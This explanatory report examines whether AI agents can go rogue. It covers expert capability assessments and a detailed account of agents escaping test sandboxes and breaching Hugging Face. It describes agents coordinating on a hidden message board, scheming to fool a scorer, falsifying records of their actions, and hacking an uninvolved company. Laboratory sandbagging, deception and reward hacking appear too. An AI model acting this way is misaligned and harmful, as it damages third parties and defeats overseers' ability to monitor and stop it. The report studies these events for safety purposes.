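# Can today's AI go rogue? The claim that it cannot, and the evidence

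## What going rogue means and how people argue that it cannot happen

An AI system goes rogue when it takes consequential actions that the people responsible for it did not authorise and would have refused. Computing pioneers such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised this worry before the technology existed, and it became a public dispute in 2026. That July, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had acted on their own, as Alex Veiga of the Associated Press reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In the best-known case, agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets.

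Some people say that rogue AI already exists. Others say that today's systems cannot go rogue, or that they pose no such risk for now. The two sides often agree on most of what the systems did, but disagree about what "rogue" means and how much one incident proves.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a file or send a message. To turn it into an agent, developers add a harness, which is ordinary software that runs a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt with the task and a list of tools, such as a browser or a command line. If the model's reply includes a command in an agreed format, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches a limit,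 so one typed sentence can set off hundreds of commands before anyone looks at the result.

An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps by using tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, defines agents in much the same way and adds that they work "with little to no human oversight". It calls the harness "scaffolding".

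Developers have two main ways of limiting what an agent can do. One is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent from affecting other systems. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes this confinement as a way to insulate tests from the wider internet. The isolation is often partial, because many tasks need some outside connection, if only to download software. The other way is to add safeguards around the model, such as filters, instructions and reviewing systems, that are meant to prevent or stop harmful actions. Safeguards vary widely in strength. An instruction never to delete a file without asking works only if the model follows it, whereas a filter in the harness that blocks the delete command works whatever the model writes, provided the agent has no other way to delete the file.

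### Misaligned behaviour and going rogue

Behaviour is misaligned when it departs from what a system's developers or users intended, whatever the cause. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him. Nobody intended that output, so Bengio and colleagues count it as misaligned. But the chatbot had hardly gone rogue, since it had no means of doing any of those things.

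Rogue behavior can have an ordinary cause: developers reward a stand-in for what they want, and the AI learns to pursue the stand-in. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent walked past it to the old location. In another experiment, feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often.

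Going rogue is narrower than misalignment. An AI goes rogue when it does something significant that the people in charge of it would not have allowed. An agent that gives files silly names is at most misaligned. If an agent breaks into a bank because a criminal told it to, that is misuse, since the person running it wanted the break-in. The definition depends on what the system did and what its operators had allowed, and does not require consciousness or malice.

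Other people use the word differently. For Veiga, an agent goes rogue when it acts beyond the task it was asked to perform, which would include correcting a typing error nobody mentioned. To many readers the word implies much more. A second article in Scientific American objected that "rogue" suggests an agent that rebelled or became malicious, and quoted the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who denied that the agent in the Hugging Face attack had really run amok. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, avoids this problem in its *Progress Report* (2026) by scoring incidents on two scales, overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries, and deceptiveness is what steps it took to avoid detection. Because the scales are separate, an agent can score high on overreach without having concealed anything.

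Alignment is also separate from control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that strong enough safety measures might keep even a misaligned system under control. Conversely, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), who apply a method from safety engineering to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, warn that a system of many interacting parts can become dangerous even when every part behaves as its makers intended.

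### Three levels of severity

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to tidy a folder of old documents. The agent finds that a colleague's folder on the same network holds duplicates of some of them. It also finds a password in one of the documents, uses it to open the colleague's folder and deletes the duplicates. This is an unauthorised action, which neither worker would have agreed to. The damage may be serious, but the agent stops when the job ends. Someone can close the program, change the password and look for a backup.

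A rogue deployment goes further. METR defines it as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". In the office, the agent might copy its harness to an idle server and start several more agents to speed up the sorting. The worker sees a message that the folder is tidy and goes home, while the agents on the server keep running. They may only be filing, but nobody knows they exist, so nobody is checking what they do next. A company that discovered them could probably still switch them off, and METR treats how hard that would be as a separate question.

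At the level of loss of control, switching the filing agents off no longer works. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording. The filing agents would have spread to computers in many organisations and would restart one another whenever an owner shut some of them down. Their tidying task is the same at all three levels, but the levels differ in how far people can still find and stop them.

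Some definitions of loss of control set a lower bar. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett and colleagues quote, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not require that the loss be permanent. For Uuk and colleagues, loss of control begins when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Read loosely, that definition might already cover the deleted duplicates. People can therefore agree on the facts of an incident and still disagree about whether anyone lost control.

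Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, classify scenarios by how many people an event harms and how badly, and by how hard it is to interrupt. They call events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The tidying agent's deletions would be a deviation. Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions, people will raise false alarms over small events, making real early warnings harder to recognise.

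### Four claims that sound alike

People who deny that AI can go rogue may mean that rogue behaviour is impossible, that it has not happened, that it does not happen in released products, or that it cannot yet cause a catastrophe. In *AI Isn’t That Dangerous*, the commentator SE Gyges (2026) moves between these claims within a few paragraphs. Under the heading "Rogue AI Aren't Real", Gyges argues that people can unplug any present system, that there was one big incident in July and no big one since, and that models mostly do as people tell them. The first argument is about catastrophe, while the second is about how often incidents occur, and in making it Gyges concedes that one did happen.

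The boldest of the four claims is that AI cannot go rogue. An October 2026 advice column for journalists in *Columbia Journalism Review* is titled *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), by Ken Archer, a philosopher who works at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, makes the fullest argument for the claim. They argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because the feared machine has fully general intelligence yet carries out a command so literally that it ruins everything around it. A truly general intelligence, they argue, would ask what the command was for. They say language models cannot do this, and call them "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has already started.

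Showing that AI cannot go rogue requires identifying a feature of these systems that rules the behaviour out. No number of uneventful runs can establish this, but one clear case would refute the claim. A case is clear when the action was consequential, no person had asked for it, and records show what the agent did and what its operators had allowed. A staged test can count, because whatever a system does in a test is something it can do, though people may argue over how much the staging contributed. Such a case would refute the plainer claim that AI systems cannot take serious actions their operators would have refused. It would not refute Archer and Suhendra's own thesis, since they accept that the Hugging Face breach took place and dispute what it was.

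A careful search of good records would support the claim that today's AI has never gone rogue, and one real incident would refute it. An incident in a simulated office would not count. But the records are poor. In *Rogue AI is already here*, David Krueger (2026) complained in March that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, had no duty to report such incidents or to let outsiders investigate them. That is a little too sweeping, because a California law that Stix and colleagues discuss lists loss of control among the safety incidents that leading developers should report. Smaller events can still easily stay private. METR's collection of incidents includes some that companies had disclosed only to METR, so a lack of news reports is weak evidence that nothing happened.

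Read literally, the claim about released products would also be disproved by a single case. Most people who make it probably mean that such behaviour is too rare in ordinary use to matter, and to support that they need a rate of incidents per task. Low rates are hard to establish. If testers run an agent 300 times and see nothing wrong, they can rule out only rates above roughly 1% at the usual 95% confidence, because an agent with a true rate of 1% would still produce a clean record about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At a thousandth of that rate, a product that carries out a million tasks a day would still go wrong about ten times a day. A rate measured in the laboratory also doesn't transfer directly to the product, which may have stronger safeguards or wider permissions. Test awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may also change how it behaves, and Bengio and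 colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests.

Whether AI could yet cause a catastrophe depends on more than its abilities. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: systems must have the abilities to undermine human control, they must tend to use those abilities harmfully, and people must deploy them with enough access to do damage. Good evidence that any one condition is missing would support the claim that today's AI cannot go rogue. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that systems lacked the abilities. To refute the claim, researchers would have to show that all three conditions hold together, which they could do before any disaster occurred. Showing each condition separately would not be enough. The Singapore Consensus treats tests of single abilities, such as self-replication, as evidence about those abilities, not as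 proof that current systems can cause full loss of control.

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence from 19 studies covering eight such abilities and tendencies, including strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. They concluded overall that loss of control is "weakly plausible", and no study did well on whether its results would hold outside the experiment.

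That verdict is about the strength of the evidence and gives no probability, so it offers limited reassurance. Uuk and colleagues add that for the most dangerous abilities, a realistic test may be one that no responsible researcher could run, so the evidence might stay weak even if the ability existed. They also acknowledge, in the sceptics' favour, that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, and still found the evidence weak. The models in their sample date from mid-2025 or earlier, and a claim that AI cannot go rogue yet needs new measurements for each generation of models.

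People who warn about rogue AI also conflate separate claims. Krueger cites three incidents from three weeks of early 2026 and concludes that the debate over whether AI can go rogue is over. If his accounts are right, they refute the claims that AI cannot go rogue and that it never has. He then writes that the prospect of an AI takeover is growing nearer by the day. To support that, he would need evidence about AI's abilities that three incidents of this size do not provide.

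### Five reasons for seeing no present risk

Those who see no present risk give five main reasons. The first is that the systems are too weak, and Gyges points to the electricity, hardware and maintenance that only people can supply. The second is that the tests were at fault. *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, by the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), argues that OpenAI had apparently not restricted its agents from hacking into outside servers. The third is that models have no intentions. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, responds to fears of plotting agents by explaining that their alarming "reasoning" is text that a model produced in response to prompts from a loop. The fourth is that training has fixed the problem. Gyges writes that getting models to follow instructions was supposed to be hard and that the work succeeded. The fifth is that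 failures are only errors. Gyges writes that agents with orders to hack something "just hacked into the wrong things".

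## Two expert assessments of what AI systems could do in early 2026

Gyges bases the argument that AI is too weak to go rogue on who controls the electricity. A more careful version lists the abilities a system would need to escape human control and checks whether current systems have them. The news site Axios took this approach in September 2026. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, it wrote "We're not there yet" about whether doomsday was possible, and cited the *International AI Safety Report* that Bengio and colleagues had published in February.

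That report contains the best-documented version of the argument. METR, which had access to models unavailable to the public, studied AI systems at almost the same time and reached a conclusion that sounds more alarming.

### The abilities a system would need

Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. They find that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas. They leave aside passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that human control weakens.

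Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant abilities and say that the list is incomplete. They define each ability by a system's observable outputs and their effects. The first is planning and acting autonomously towards short-term and long-term goals. The others are deception, persuasion, evading oversight, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness (using information about oneself and one's circumstances) and autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies or variants of oneself).

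The evidence of deception and evasion of oversight came mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about what they had done when the researchers confronted them. In another case, an AI playing a game explained its silence to another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. The phrase "at all costs" probably contributed to the models' behavior in the first experiment, and making a false excuse in a game is far easier than defeating a company's monitoring.

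Situational awareness was further along, since leading models could often tell when they were being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. A low score may therefore understate what a model can do, which makes findings of inability less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. Their chapter on loss of control gives no test results for theory of mind.

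The finding rests most heavily on two weaknesses. First, agents were poor at working alone for long periods; they consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In programming, they could reliably complete some tasks that would take a person about half an hour. Second, models were poor at keeping themselves running when people wanted to shut them down. In one laboratory study, a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. But models could not reliably complete other steps towards replication, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computing power.

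Loss of control would also require a system to combine several of these abilities in sequence, over a long period and outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems could not do this. When models did show such behaviour, they typically failed in basic ways or researchers detected it.

Some experts consider human extinction from AI plausible. Others think that AI will never acquire the abilities this would require, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

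Experts also disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough, and at what level. The finding that current systems fall short is therefore less precise than it sounds, because there is no agreed threshold. This hardly mattered in early 2026, because an agent that loses track of its own progress would fall below any plausible threshold. It matters more as agents improve, because nobody could say with confidence that a system had reached the threshold.

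### Means, motive and opportunity

Bengio and colleagues surveyed published research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, also draws on evidence that the public cannot see. For an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, and how quickly it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

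METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and how well it would withstand security and monitoring. The choice of internal agents matters because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, an AI system with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Agents that do engineering work inside an AI company probably have more of these chances than most AI systems.

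METR sorted its evidence under three headings: "means" (the harmful actions that agents could take), "motive" (whether they might attempt them), and "opportunity" (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place). These roughly match the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set out.

To study means, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as finding security flaws or rewriting existing software. On these tasks, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without access to the original code, and agents succeeded on some programs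 that would take a person weeks. They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

METR's figure of days or weeks is much longer than the half-hour that Bengio and colleagues reported, partly because of timing and access. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025, while METR tested the companies' best internal models a few months later. The two figures also measure different things. Half an hour is the length of programming task that agents could complete reliably. Days or weeks refers to projects in which an agent could easily check whether an attempt had worked and try again if it had not.

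To assess motive, METR collected incidents from companies' public documents, private disclosures and its own tests. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. In some apparent successes on METR's longer tasks, the agent had hacked the test or cheated in some other way. But METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. METR also gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, so the common complaint that such findings come from contrived set-ups applies less here than usual.

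"Motive" in this sense can be as modest as a habit of cutting corners. Even with no interest in power, an agent with that habit might start unauthorised copies of itself to finish a job sooner, like the filing agent that spread to an idle server in the earlier example.

The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, because of how they were built. This lets the people overseeing them search the written reasoning for signs of trouble. The companies also said they had not deliberately trained this reasoning to look legible. Such training might have made it a poorer guide to how the models reached their answers. Monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and were fallible.

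METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but that they lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR later explained that agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents' measured weaknesses largely explain both limits, since hiding from investigators takes stealth, and surviving a shutdown takes some ability to anticipate what the defenders will do. METR's conclusion is about whether agents could have started a rogue deployment, not whether any did.

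### What the companies could hold back

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. It acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted without any note.

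METR needs good relations with the companies it assesses, and this affected smaller decisions too. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made only minor edits and additions in response.

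A company has more reason to withhold embarrassing evidence than reassuring evidence, so any missing evidence probably points towards greater risk. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible would still hold if such evidence were released, but the finding that agents could not make them robust depends more on trust that the companies held back nothing important. METR says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, and it stands by those conclusions.

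### Why both findings can be true

The two findings are compatible because they concern different levels of severity. In February, Bengio and colleagues found AI systems too weak to escape human control. In May, METR found that agents at four companies could plausibly have run without anyone's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues were considering loss of control, which people might never reverse, while METR was considering whether a few agents could go unnoticed for a while.

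The second half of METR's conclusion supports the February finding. If a company can find a large rogue deployment by investigating, and can shut the agents down by making that a priority, then regaining control is neither impossible nor extremely costly.

In early 2026, the argument that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities was a good answer to predictions of imminent catastrophe, but a poor one to warnings that agents might take serious unauthorised actions or keep running after people thought they had stopped. Axios used the International AI Safety Report accurately, citing it only on doomsday and adding that some agents had already acted beyond human understanding. People who cite the same report to show that AI cannot go rogue at all overstate its findings.

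### How long the finding lasted

A finding that AI lacks some ability goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in the nine months between their evidence cut-off and the Axios article (2^(9/7) ≈ 2.4), and about 3.3 by December 2026. The trend is for task length and may not hold for stealth or replication. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Two months after METR published that forecast, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR later investigated the attack.

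In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier finding. The document came out of a May meeting with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. It states that evidence for the relevant abilities is growing, but that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control". The source cited for this is the February report, so although the statement is dated July, the evidence behind it is from before December 2025. Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

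The rest of their discussion is less reassuring. They add abilities missing from the February list of seven, such as acquiring money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. They describe projects in which existing agents act highly independently and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They write that scientists have "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace.

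Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also warn that the worst behaviour testers find sets only a lower limit on the harm a system could do. This is a problem for every version of the argument that today's AI lacks the ability to go rogue, because a model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The testers may have used the wrong prompt, given it too few tools or stopped too early.

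### The December 2026 cyber range

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model must break into without human help. The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Unlike in its earlier ranges, AISI planted no weak route in Zero Energy for models to find.

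OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Constantin gives the median time to a solution as 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

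The change has been fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, though AISI recorded only three successes in ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. That does not firmly establish that the model couldn't do it, because AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, as the news site Thesis9 reports in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

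The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what the public versions would do. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as intruders with a foothold. The network had automated defences but no security staff monitoring it. According to Thesis9, it was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

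The result bears most on long autonomous work, one of the abilities that Bengio and colleagues found lacking in February. They wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. A model that works unaided for 15 hours, or nearly two days in the case of GPT-6 Astra, and finds a route that nobody planted has overcome both problems in at least one field. The result also bears on offensive hacking, which Bengio and colleagues mention as one way a system might stop people from regaining control.

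AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can do either of two things. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal, which is closer to what the models did in Zero Energy. Results on real software and hardware were less complete. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges classed as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but solved none in the top class, "Elite".

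Zero Energy reveals much less about METR's reasons for thinking that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust. Devising a new attack from a general instruction probably takes some strategic judgement, so agents' weakness in that area may have shrunk. Zero Energy did not test stealth, because nobody was watching the network. Irregular's set of 22 short, well-defined tasks did include evasion among its subjects, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. But those tasks don't show whether an agent could hide a large operation from investigators for weeks.

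The models also had no internet access, so the runs did not test whether they could rent computing power or keep copies of themselves running elsewhere. The network had no real users for them to deceive or persuade. AISI had also told the models to break in, so the result is evidence about means but does not help answer METR's question about motive.

By December 2026, the February finding needed revising, even though nobody had shown that an AI system could cause loss of control. Anyone who still argues that AI lacks the ability to go rogue has to rely on weaknesses in stealth, replication and combining several abilities, and show that the newest models still have those weaknesses, which is becoming harder to do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting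 harder to measure.

METR had tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, but no second Frontier Risk Report seems to have appeared by early December. Instead, METR published three narrower pieces on Anthropic alone, two of them about a different danger, the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a great deal of internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

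The third piece, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is closer to the subject of rogue deployments. It examines Anthropic's own account of misalignment and relies only on the company's internal risk report. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing. No company had such a right over the Frontier Risk Report.

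## OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

Zero Energy did not settle whether an agent would attack someone without being asked. Agents running on OpenAI's models had already done so in July 2026, when they escaped their sandboxes during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole affair, from the first warning signs in spring to the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the chains of thought, and the messages that agents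 had sent one another. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's report, which they had not seen.

### The test and the warning signs

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn a known security flaw into a working attack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a target program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions forbid any other method. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure its models' maximum hacking ability.

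About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use and trained to be persistent and collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could download software through Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran for that purpose. Many agents in separate sandboxes shared the same copy of Artifactory, and they came to use it to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

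According to OpenAI, the trouble began during training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on Google Drive links the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory but failed, leaving a file behind. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login details, so they could do this without hacking anything.

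By 26 May, agents had used a security flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on tips from the message board. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. A month later, on 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

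Agents kept using Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. This time responders found that someone had taken it over. They rebuilt the service, which erased the old messages, and blocked the flaw. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. The company restarted its security tests on 7 July.

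Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The 27 June alarm supports the claim that it failed to act, since people looked at the behaviour, understood roughly what it was and let it continue. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

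### The message board

OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym on 7 July, each in its own sandbox. Within hours, some had found a new way to reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 set up what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag, and it asked the other agents for ideas.

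Dozens of agents joined the board within hours. One wrote in its chain of thought, "We've found other agents!" Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Most of the agents OpenAI had launched never found the board.

Less than an hour after the board opened, one agent suggested that they could work out any flag from published information about the test. A few hours later, another retrieved a real flag from its target and confirmed that the method gave the same answer. At that point, any of them could have used the method to cheat and pass.

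The agents held back because they expected an automated scorer to examine the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a scorer that checks whether an agent obtained the flag through the assigned flaw. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

So hundreds of agents spent several days trying to get past it. Some built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack and tried to swap them in. Others set traps that would send information about the scorer back to the board. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contain small falsifications, which all looked like tests.

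Some of these experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. An agent might end its run by submitting an answer that triggered a trap, which helped only the agents still running. Agents that had already seen a forbidden flag called themselves "poisoned" and expected to fail anyway, so they had little to lose. One agent with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed under pressure from others, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed the traps later removed its own, because it put the risk to its task at more than 10% and saw little benefit.

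The agents also developed a division of labour. One agent, which had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but more time, handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents asked one another to hold off using shared tools and vetoed plans they thought risky. These checks did not always work. One agent announced a high-stakes plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead.

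### The break-in and its discovery

Hugging Face was a side project for the agents at first. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed that the site hosted a restricted dataset recording another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone could get in. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board.

Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated files, and it worked. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. About 700 took part in all. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

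OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They launched part of the attack from a computing environment they had broken into, which belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

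The attack died down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but think an outside process ended the agents' runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

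A different episode alerted OpenAI. On 19 July, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control over part of the company's own research systems. Some of them ran on another internal model and used keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. A monitoring tool raised the alarm, and about five and a half hours later staff began stopping the runs. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of the credentials while dealing with an intruder. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

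### How the agents came to do it

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates each attempt, and training makes the methods behind high scores more likely. If a model gets a high score by cheating, training makes the model more likely to cheat again. Earning a good score in a way that the task's designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

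OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found examples of agents earning rewards by exploiting weaknesses in their set-up. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It exploited a weakness to get hold of the hidden library and copied it exactly. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time directly.

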